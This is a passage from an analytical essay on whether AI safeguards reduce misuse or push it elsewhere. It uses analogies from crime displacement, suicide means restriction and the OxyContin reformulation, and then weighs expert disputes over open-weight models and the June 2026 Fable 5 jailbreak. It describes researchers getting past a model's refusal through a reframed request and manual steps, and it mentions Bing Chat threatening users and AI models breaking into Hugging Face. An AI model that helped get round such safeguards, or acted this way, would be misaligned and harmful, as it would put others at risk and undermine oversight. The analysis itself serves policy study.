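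The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends using the percentages only as a general guide, and notes that two reviewers judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Researchers also miss some displacement, because offenders may move to another police force's area or take up a crime that victims rarely report, such as internet fraud.

Other studies suggest that displacement is usually limited. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) concluded that displacement is "far from inevitable" and diffusion of benefits more likely when police concentrate on particular places. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a randomised experiment in Lowell, Massachusetts, that found no significant displacement to surrounding areas. It also cites a British programme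 to improve poor neighbourhoods, where researchers checked 383 surrounding zones and found diffusion in 23 percent and displacement in 2 percent.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and how many opportunities those alternatives offer. A casual shoplifter probably won't travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has installed cameras. Career criminals, people who steal for money, and people with a drug addiction are more likely to look for another target. They usually choose one close to home that requires skills they already have.

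Diffusion occurs partly because offenders don't know exactly where a measure applies. If thieves hear that police are watching one car park, they may avoid the neighbouring ones too. Similarly, if a developer publicised that it had traced and banned a group of scammers, other scammers might worry about using even models with weaker monitoring.

### Gas and suicide in Britain

In the early 1960s, the gas that British homes used for cooking and heating contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, and it accounted for more than 40 percent of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then changed to less poisonous gas. Critics of such measures commonly argue that people who want to die will find another method.

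Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, examined suicides in England and Wales and in Scotland from 1960 to 1971. Suicides by gas fell markedly among men and women of all ages as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. Kreitman thought the drop in carbon monoxide was probably the cause, and argued that neither better psychiatric services nor the work of voluntary organisations could have produced such changes. Total suicides in England and Wales also fell, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides continued to increase in most other European countries, according to Clark and Mayhew (1988) in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*.

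Kreitman found that suicides by other methods had generally increased, and markedly in some groups, although the story is often told as if nobody changed methods. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) compiles figures from earlier studies that allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall this increase could have offset.

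In Scotland, annual gas suicides fell by 4.0 per 100,000 people between 1962 and 1975, while suicides by other methods rose by about 3.1. If the whole rise was displacement, it offset about 77 percent of the fall (d ≈ 0.77). In England and Wales, by one set of figures, the rise in other methods offset less than a tenth of the fall in gas suicides. Another study in the same review found a larger rise of 28 percent, which would have offset about two fifths of the fall. These estimates of displacement are too high if suicides by other methods would have risen anyway, and too low if they would have fallen.

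Results from other countries show why the underlying trend matters. In the Netherlands, gas suicides almost disappeared after the gas supply changed, but the total suicide rate rose by 31 percent, which could be mistaken for evidence that the measure backfired. Annual gas suicides fell by 13.6 per million people, while suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million. Even if everyone who would have used gas had switched methods, most of that increase would remain unexplained. In Belgium, the total rose by 34 percent although gas had accounted for only about 4 percent of suicides. Something else must have been driving the rate up in both countries.

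Lim and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons in 26 countries and found no consistent pattern of equivalent increases in other suicide methods. Restrictions looked most promising when the poison was both common and very lethal. They note that many attempts are impulsive, so an obstacle can prevent or delay them, and that people who switch methods may choose one that is easier to survive. Restrictions can therefore save lives even when people switch, if the new method is less lethal.

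The quality of this evidence varies. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) assessed 20 reviews covering 179 studies. They rated 12 of the reviews critically low in quality but found no critical weakness in the one by Lim and colleagues. They concluded that several kinds of restriction work. For instance, a few studies found that screen doors on railway platforms reduced deaths there, with no evidence of an increase at other sites.

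### OxyContin and heroin

In August 2010, the maker of OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, replaced it with a version that was harder to crush or dissolve, to stop people from misusing it. The new version reduced misuse of OxyContin, but many people who had misused the drug switched to heroin.

In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) compared US states by how common OxyContin misuse was before the drug was reformulated. If the new version pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states with the most previous misuse, and they did. This comparison is more convincing than the national rise in heroin deaths, because a cause that affected every state equally wouldn't produce the same pattern. It could still mislead if heroin was becoming easier to buy in those states for some other reason.

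Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, also examined the timing and found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Heroin deaths rose more in places where both heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They estimated that for each opioid death the new version prevented, there was one additional heroin death.

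On that estimate, d was about 1 and the measure saved no lives during the study period. This supports an ineffectiveness claim about deaths. Calling the measure a backfire depends on the other harms of heroin. Heroin is illegal, its strength varies unpredictably, and people who inject it risk infections such as hepatitis. If as many people died as before and the survivors were worse off, total harm increased. A full account would also include people who never started misusing OxyContin because the new version was harder to misuse. That benefit could take years to appear in the death figures.

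### Corrections that seemed to strengthen false beliefs

Some well-known backfire effects have not recurred in larger studies. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) had American students read mock news articles that contained a misleading political claim, with or without a correction. In one experiment, conservatives who read that inspectors had not found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq were more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed them than conservatives who saw no correction. The finding became known as "the backfire effect", and people cited it as a reason not to correct false beliefs.

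Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same effect in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing divisive ones where a backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired. People's beliefs generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were unwelcome to their political side.

The original experiment may have detected a real reaction among those students at that time. But its result came from a subgroup in a small study, where chance can easily produce a striking difference. The backfire that Fukui reported among AI characters in Japanese has a similar weakness. A critic who cites a surprising backfire should therefore be able to point to a larger study that tried to repeat it.

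### When substitution is partial and when it is complete

| Measure | Alternative | Motive to use it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt laws | Driving faster or less carefully | Usually weak | Small or none |
| Safer racing cars | Driving faster | Strong | About complete |
| Local crime prevention | Other places, targets or methods | Varies by offender | Usually partial or none |
| Less poisonous gas | Other methods, many less lethal | Often strong but brief | Partial |
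| Reformulated OxyContin | Heroin | Strong and lasting | About complete in deaths |

Much of the difference comes from how close the substitute is. Heroin has effects similar to OxyContin's and was cheap and available in many places. A shoplifter who has to cross town can get the same goods, but with much more effort. For AI, a close substitute is another model that gives the same result with similar time and skill. A scammer who wants a persuasive email in good English has many, but someone who needs a new model's unusual ability to find security holes may have none until open-weight models catch up.

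Motive matters just as much. An obstacle can stop someone in a brief crisis or a teenager acting on a whim, but a person with an opioid addiction has a reason to look for an alternative every day. Criminals who make a living from hacking are closer to the person with an addiction. In the Cisco Talos logs, one attacker switched to an unprotected model after a refusal, but others stayed with commercial tools, perhaps because those tools were convenient or familiar.

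Changes in behaviour harm different people in different cases. A driver who speeds because she feels protected can still injure herself, which gives her a reason to stop well short of cancelling the benefit of the protection. A criminal who switches to another AI model has the trouble of switching, while strangers suffer the harm. Risk compensation among honest AI users may also be greater than among drivers if other people suffer from their mistakes. For example, a clinic manager who trusts a model's safety filter might stop checking its advice to patients.

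People also have to notice a measure before they can respond to it. Drivers know when they are wearing a seat belt, and people who misused OxyContin could tell at once that the pill had changed. Households had less reason to notice that their gas contained less carbon monoxide. A hidden AI safeguard might likewise keep some misusers from switching to another model, because they may not realise that they received a subtly weakened answer and that another model would do better. But hiding a safeguard deceives legitimate users, as the dispute over Fable 5's covert limits on AI research showed.

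These cases can supply starting values for d when weighing a safeguard's benefits and costs. In the earlier example, the safeguard stops 600 attempts that would each do $100,000 of harm. With a d of 0.77, the upper estimate for Scottish gas suicides, it would avert $13.8 million of harm. With a d of 1, as in the estimate for OxyContin deaths, it would avert nothing and still cost $0.5 million in false alarms. A critic who assumes complete displacement should explain why the attackers would behave more like people with an opioid addiction than like casual shoplifters.

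### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Distance and unfamiliarity limit crime displacement, but they hardly exist online. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that offenders are less likely to move to places farther from their usual area, because an unfamiliar place takes effort to learn and is riskier. An attacker can open another chatbot in seconds and type the same request. Running a large open-weight model takes more skill and equipment, but an attacker can pay a company to run one.

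People attacking AI safeguards can also immediately share what they learn. A burglar who works out how to defeat a new lock has to teach the technique to others, who then have to practise it, but a universal jailbreak posted online may need no practice at all. Studies of crime prevention therefore give little guidance on how fast a bypass will spread.

Software is also much harder to remove from circulation than a physical product. People who switch to heroin have to keep buying it, and police can seize supplies or arrest dealers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely and share copies. Restrictions on gas or pesticides can work for decades, while an AI safeguard may lose most of its value when an equally capable unprotected model appears.

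Copying also helps defenders. A bridge barrier protects only one bridge, but a developer can deploy a better classifier to all its users overnight. This favours defenders as long as most attackers depend on models that a developer controls.

The speed at which AI changes also limits what researchers can learn. Cohen and Einav had 15 years of data on a device that barely changed. An AI developer may replace both a model and its safeguards within months, so a 15-year study would describe systems that few people still used.

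Averages are much less reassuring when one success can do enormous harm. Road safety and crime studies count thousands of events, and no single burglary or crash accounts for much of the total. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 people who would each do $10,000 of damage and one who would do $100 million. If only the last person switches to another model and succeeds, 1 percent of the attempts have moved elsewhere, along with about 99 percent of the harm. Research on crime suggests this pattern is plausible, since committed offenders are more likely than casual ones to look for another way. To estimate d for the most dangerous kinds of misuse, researchers would have to study the few people capable of them, because they can infer little about those people from the behavior of shoplifters and commuters.

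## Weighing experts who disagree

Few readers can check for themselves whether a jailbreak works, whether the answers it extracts are sound virology, or whether a criminal could have got them elsewhere. They have to rely on experts, who often contradict one another. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two rival experts to believe. He suggested five kinds of evidence:

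- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- whether other experts agree
- what qualified people think of each expert, including formal credentials
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record.

Some philosophers object that using this evidence well requires some of the expertise that laypeople lack. The objection is more serious for some kinds of evidence than for others. A reader needs no training to find out who employs an expert, but does need some to tell a good rebuttal from one that is merely confident.

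### Claims that no single expert covers

Goldman distinguishes "esoteric" statements, which only experts can assess, from "exoteric" ones, which outsiders can check. "This answer describes a laboratory method that works" is esoteric for most people. "The testers asked a model without safeguards the same question" is exoteric, because anyone can check the test report.

A layperson can rarely follow an expert's whole argument, but can still see how experts respond to each other's objections. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves several unanswered, though Goldman treats this as a fallible sign. He trusts quick and fluent replies even less, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing the subject better.

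AI safeguards are hard to assess because a complete claim about one usually involves several fields. Suppose a critic argues that a new jailbreak will lead to biological attacks. A security researcher can say whether the jailbreak works reliably, and a biologist can say whether the answers it produces are correct. A machine-learning specialist can compare those answers with what open-weight models already provide, and a terrorism researcher can estimate how likely anyone is to act on them. If each expert is 80 percent sure that their own step holds, and the steps are independent, the whole claim has a 41 percent chance of being true.

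Credentials are also informative mainly within the field that awarded them. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because the people who award a degree vouch that its holder has mastered their field. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can judge the jailbreak, but almost no evidence that they can judge the virology. When a famous AI researcher says that a safeguard is useless against terrorists, a reader should ask which part of that claim the researcher has studied.

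### How far one opinion should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much an expert's statement should change someone's mind:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds of the safeguard failing, as estimated before the expert speaks, and the posterior odds are the odds estimated afterwards. If the expert says the safeguard fails, the likelihood ratio is the chance that they would say so if the safeguard did fail, divided by the chance that they would say so if the safeguard worked.

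For example, a reader might start at even odds that a safeguard fails. If a disinterested expert says "it fails" 80 percent of the time when a safeguard fails and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't, hearing that expert say "it fails" multiplies the reader's odds by 4 and raises their belief from 50 to 80 percent. An expert with an interest in the answer, such as an adviser to a rival company, might say "it fails" 90 percent of the time when a safeguard fails and 60 percent of the time when it doesn't. Hearing "it fails" from that expert instead would multiply the reader's odds by only 1.5 and raise their belief from 50 to 60 percent.

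The interested expert is much more informative when speaking against that interest. This expert says "it works" 10 percent of the time when the safeguard fails and 40 percent of the time when it works, a ratio of one quarter. Hearing "it works" therefore lowers the reader's belief that the safeguard fails from 50 to 20 percent, the same drop as if the disinterested expert had said it. For the same reason, a company's report that attackers beat its classifiers deserves more weight than its report that they didn't.

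An interest can make an expert less reliable even if the expert doesn't lie. Goldman gives the example of a witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire, and whose future work depends on giving strong testimony now. He also cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Some of this gap could have arisen without bias, if companies mostly funded studies of drugs they already had reason to think were good.

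Bias is harder to spot when a whole field shares it. Goldman notes that researchers who compete for funding may habitually overstate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. In AI, such pressures favour different conclusions for different groups. A developer wants its safeguards to look strong, a security consultant gains a reputation by breaking them, and a safety organisation's donors may give more when the danger looks larger. Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for any of these groups, so the percentages above are only illustrative.

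### When more experts add nothing

If two independent, disinterested experts both say that the safeguard fails, the reader multiplies the odds by 4 twice. Even odds become 16 to 1, and belief rises to 94 percent. If the second expert only repeats the first one's report, belief stays at 80 percent.

Goldman proves this by splitting the combined likelihood ratio into two parts. One is the first expert's ratio, 4. The other is

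P(second agrees | first says "it fails", and it does) ÷ P(second agrees | first says "it fails", and it doesn't)

A blind follower always agrees, so both probabilities are 1 and the second part is 1. Someone who agrees with the first expert 40 percent of the time, whether or not the first is right, also adds nothing. The second expert adds evidence only by being more likely to agree when the first is right. If the second agrees 90 percent of the time when the safeguard fails and 45 percent of the time when it doesn't, the second part is 2, the combined ratio is 8, and belief rises to 89 percent.

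An expert can achieve this independence in two ways. One is to start from scratch, as a second red team does when it attacks a model without seeing the first team's jailbreak. The other is to check the first expert's reasoning for flaws that the first expert missed, and find none. Ten news articles that merely quote the same red-teamer don't provide independent support.

Counting experts can mislead, since a small group of reliable people who form their views independently can outweigh a large group who don't. Goldman wouldn't side with scientific creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

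Researchers who worry about AI also work in separate groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from two of them: AI ethics, which has concentrated on injustice and other tangible harms, and AI safety, which is mostly about anticipating risks from more capable systems. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Many of the researchers had no reason to engage, since someone studying bias in hiring software needn't discuss deceptive models. But if specialists in one field rarely examine the other's arguments, wide agreement within a field is weaker evidence than a reader might assume from the number of papers.

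### Track records and test questions

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get, because statements that only experts can assess today often become easy to check later. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A red-teamer's prediction that a new model's safeguards will last less than a day is also easy to check later, but an expert's prediction that a safeguard will prevent one pandemic in the next 50 years isn't.

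In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, said 2.3 percent, and specialists said 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI models. The specialists did somewhat better, but a reader who relied on either group would have expected much weaker systems.

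In a 2025 study, the institute also asked biology and biosecurity specialists about safeguards. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The figure rose to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4 percent with strong safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders. The specialists clearly think the two measures together would remove most of the added risk, though the estimate doesn't separate their effects. They typically expected models to match the virologists after 2030, but later testing suggested that one already had. Their poor forecast of timing doesn't mean they are wrong about what would reduce the risk, but their judgement on that has no track record yet.

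The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by their track records. An analyst asks each expert test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each question, the expert estimates three numbers: a low value that the true answer has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

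The analyst then calculates two scores. Calibration measures how well the expert's stated chances match the results. With 20 questions, about two true answers should fall outside the expert's ranges. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, because an expert who always answers "between zero and a billion" may be right but is no help. The weight is

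weight = calibration × information

and experts whose calibration is below a set level get no weight at all. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the question of interest.

Suppose three experts each answer 20 questions. Ana has one true answer below her ranges and one above, with the rest split evenly around her middle values, so her calibration score is 1. Ben has two below and two above, and scores 0.62. Carla has five below and five above, and scores about 0.0001, because a well-calibrated person would almost never miss that often. If Ben's information score is twice Ana's, he gets 55 percent of the weight and she gets 45 percent. Carla gets almost no weight, regardless of her reputation or how narrow her ranges are.

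For AI safeguards, test questions could come from unpublished results, such as the hours a red team needed to find its first universal jailbreak or the share of traffic a new classifier flagged. Hong and colleagues' trial would have made a good question before they published it, because far fewer novices completed the core tasks than the researchers had expected.

Critics of the method doubt that skill on the test questions carries over to the question being studied. Someone who predicts jailbreak times well may know nothing about how many people want to build a biological weapon, and nobody can write 20 test questions about past AI-assisted pandemics. Calibration scores from 10 or 20 questions also depend partly on luck, and the final answer can depend on one or two people. The decision analyst Robert Clemen reported in 2008 that the weights didn't clearly beat a simple average when he checked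 them on questions he had held back. Cooke and his colleagues later examined more studies and reported that the weights usually did. The method is also poor at detecting conflicts of interest, because an expert could answer the test questions honestly and shade only the answer that affects an employer.

### Why AI experts disagree

If experts disagree because some of them haven't seen the relevant evidence, the better-informed ones deserve more trust. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to see whether they disagree for this reason. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity.) Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while the other expects advanced AI to act more like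 an agent with its own drives, including self-preservation.

Many respondents hadn't studied the arguments for concern. For instance, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew such concepts well were less likely to hold the tool view. "Scalable oversight", for example, means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents familiar with this concept, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

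Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but his data only weakly support this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, their opinions barely changed, even when the passage argued for concern.

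The sample has problems too. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied. About ten of the 111 were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme, so they may have learned the same arguments from the same people. Field also asked about future AI systems that outperform the best human scientists, not about whether any particular safeguard works. His survey helps explain why two experts might start from different prior odds, but not which of them is right about a classifier.

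Knowing more doesn't guarantee better judgement. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty aren't significantly more likely to be true. This is a good reason to prefer an expert's test results to their hunches. The argument is weaker for questions where experts get quick feedback, such as whether a jailbreak works.

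The *International AI Safety Report* takes another approach to disagreement by having people with different views write and review one document. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback. The reviewers included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The writers accepted the comments they thought appropriate. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the work, has final responsibility for the text.

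Where the evidence doesn't settle a question, Bengio and colleagues can describe several possible outcomes without choosing one. For example, they consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. They make no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for people who want different policies to work together. They state that their report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor or government. A critic who quotes a sentence from it therefore can't claim that 100 experts endorsed that sentence, though the sentence has held up to more critical review than most papers on AI.

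### The open-model dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 200 companies and other organisations eventually signed. The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall a released model and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

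Three days later, the chip maker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that develop and share open security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* makes a similar case and asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Many of the Alliance's members had signed the letter.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter the same day in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and agreed that they widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

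They disagree about whether giving everyone a capable model helps defenders or attackers more, but they mostly argue about different dangers. The Alliance writes about cybersecurity, and its main example is the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei, whose example is biology, worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Both could be right, because a company can repair a security hole within days of finding it, but nobody can immunise people that fast.

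Neither side addresses the other's best example. The letter and the Alliance's statement don't discuss biological weapons, and Amodei's post doesn't discuss defenders whom closed models refuse to help. The Alliance and Amodei published on the same day, so they had little chance to reply to each other. Neither side offers a measurement. The Hugging Face case shows that an open model helped one defender, but not how much such models help attackers. Amodei's argument is a prediction about future models, and the best trial so far found that the models of mid-2025 gave novices little benefit.

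Both sides have money at stake. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. Anthropic sells access to closed models and is preparing to go public, and plentiful open models could reduce its profit margins. Amodei also wants the US to stop selling powerful chips to China, which would take customers away from Nvidia and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

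Statements against interest deserve more attention here. Amodei points out that banning Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, so his opposition to a ban is more informative than his doubts about open models. However, some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, which gave him another reason to disown the idea. Google and OpenAI signed the letter although both offer mostly closed models. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because signing committed them to very little and OpenAI was dealing with the embarrassment of its models having broken into Hugging Face.

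The number of signatures adds little evidence, because the companies endorsed one text and many sell chips, cloud services or software that would benefit from cheap models. Security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks know a great deal about cyberattacks, but their signatures aren't evidence about biological viruses. A reader who starts at even odds and gives each side's testimony a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in its own favour will still be at even odds.

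Amodei says rigorous testing before release should settle the question. Such tests can show what a model would do for an attacker, provided the testers first remove its safeguards, as an attacker could. They are less suited to measuring how much it would help defenders, which depends on how many hospitals and software companies would use the model and how quickly they would make repairs. To compare the benefits to each side, researchers would have to give the same model to teams of attackers and defenders, separately for each kind of threat.

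### The burden of proof

Officials often have to decide before such experiments have been run. The outcome then depends on which side has to prove its case. In 2024, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. They wanted more research on marginal risk and a plan for which policies would suit which circumstances.

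Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard can prevent people from getting the evidence they need. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence.

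Casper and colleagues propose different standards of evidence for two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as requirements to register powerful models, report serious incidents and let outsiders assess the risks.

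They respond to the complaint that paperwork burdens developers by noting that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it. They respond to the worry that reporting leads to stricter rules later by arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded people. They are less careful when they call the downside of requiring registration "practically negligible" without estimating it.

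Casper and colleagues also apply a version of Goldman's test of interests. They say the 2024 article didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies, including Meta and several AI start-ups. These ties are a reason to give those authors' call for caution less weight, but they don't show that the argument is wrong.

The two camps are closer than this exchange suggests. The 2024 article had already called for incident reporting and monitoring, though it didn't say what regulators should do. Later in 2025, Bommasani and 19 co-authors argued in *Science* that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. Bommasani and Casper both helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious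 harm.

The stakes can determine how much proof to demand for a claim that a safeguard backfires. Suppose that a safeguard is worth $29.5 million a year if it works, as in the earlier example, and does $10 million of net harm a year if it backfires. Removing it is better only if the chance that it backfires is above 75 percent. A reader who puts that chance at 60 percent after hearing one interested expert should keep the safeguard, while a reader who puts it at 80 percent after hearing one disinterested expert should remove it. If the two dollar figures were swapped, any chance above 25 percent would justify removal, and the burden of proof would fall on the safeguard's defenders.

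A developer can use the same figures to decide when more evidence is worth paying for. At 60 percent, keeping the safeguard has an expected value of $5.8 million a year. If a study could establish with certainty whether the safeguard works, the developer would keep it only if it did, and the expected value would rise to $11.8 million. The study is therefore worth up to $6 million for each year that the developer would use the result. This supports Casper and colleagues' view that uncertainty is a reason to require tests and reports, as long as these are informative and cost less than the mistakes they prevent.

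In the dispute over open models, a ban would be a substantive rule, and neither Amodei nor the letter's signatories want one. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing looks like a process rule, and the letter praises rigorous evaluation. But he doesn't say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If the developer only has to publish the result, modest evidence would justify the rule. But if the developer may not release the model, the rule becomes substantive for that model, and the government would need good evidence that the test predicts real harm.

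## The dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a commercial AI model, on the basis of one jailbreak report. Its developer, Anthropic, then shut the model down for everyone. Officials held that the model's safeguards had failed. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and many security experts argued that the shutdown helped attackers. The case therefore includes both a claim that a company's safeguards were ineffective and a claim that a government's response backfired.

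### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that only vetted defenders can use. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials hadn't objected.

That week, researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5, found a way round its safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed from interviews with people on several sides. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that the hacking abilities of every leading developer's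 models worried him. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

Sources disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no explanation of the threat. President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

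The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 pm. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had given the company only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

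On 15 June security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised the letter, and about 100 people signed it, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. Talks in Washington reached an impasse the next day. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but the impossibility proofs suggest that no developer can supply these for a useful model. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after an absence of more than 18 days.

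### Whether it was a jailbreak

Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. In the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known security holes and new code in which they had planted holes. Fable 5 refused when asked directly to look for security problems, but the researchers then got it to deal with the holes through what Moussouris considers an ordinary defensive request followed by several manual steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a hole.

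The security writer Bruce Schneier took this as a plain failure, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Moussouris denied that it was a bypass, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with her in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The disagreement is partly about words. The model refused one request and then did closely related work in response to another, so the researchers did get past a safeguard, but only for a few kinds of task. Such a narrow jailbreak can produce harmless answers.

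Anthropic says the technique unlocked only requests within its safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. This explanation fits most of what Amazon found, since Anthropic lists fixing known vulnerabilities as benign. The exploit fits less well. Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk work that its classifiers should block, so by its own rules the safeguard seems to have failed at least once.

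### What each side had seen and stood to gain

| Party | Claim | What it had seen | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | The jailbreak unlocks dangerous hacking abilities | Amazon's findings and calls from other companies | A feud with Anthropic; blame for any attack that followed |
| Amazon | Users can get information that would help in a cyberattack | Its own tests | At least $13 billion invested in Anthropic |
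| Anthropic | The jailbreak is narrow, and other models can do the same | The report and its own tests of other models | Sales of its best public model; a planned share listing |
| Katie Moussouris | The model did what defenders need, and the controls harm defence | The report | A business that helps clients handle security holes; a seat on a Commerce Department advisory committee |
| Signatories of the open letter | Fable 5 isn't uniquely good at hacking | Other models in daily use, but not the report | Access to better tools; some work for Anthropic's rivals |
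| CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | The safeguards are extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic reports it | The old and new safeguards | Belongs to the department that imposed the controls |

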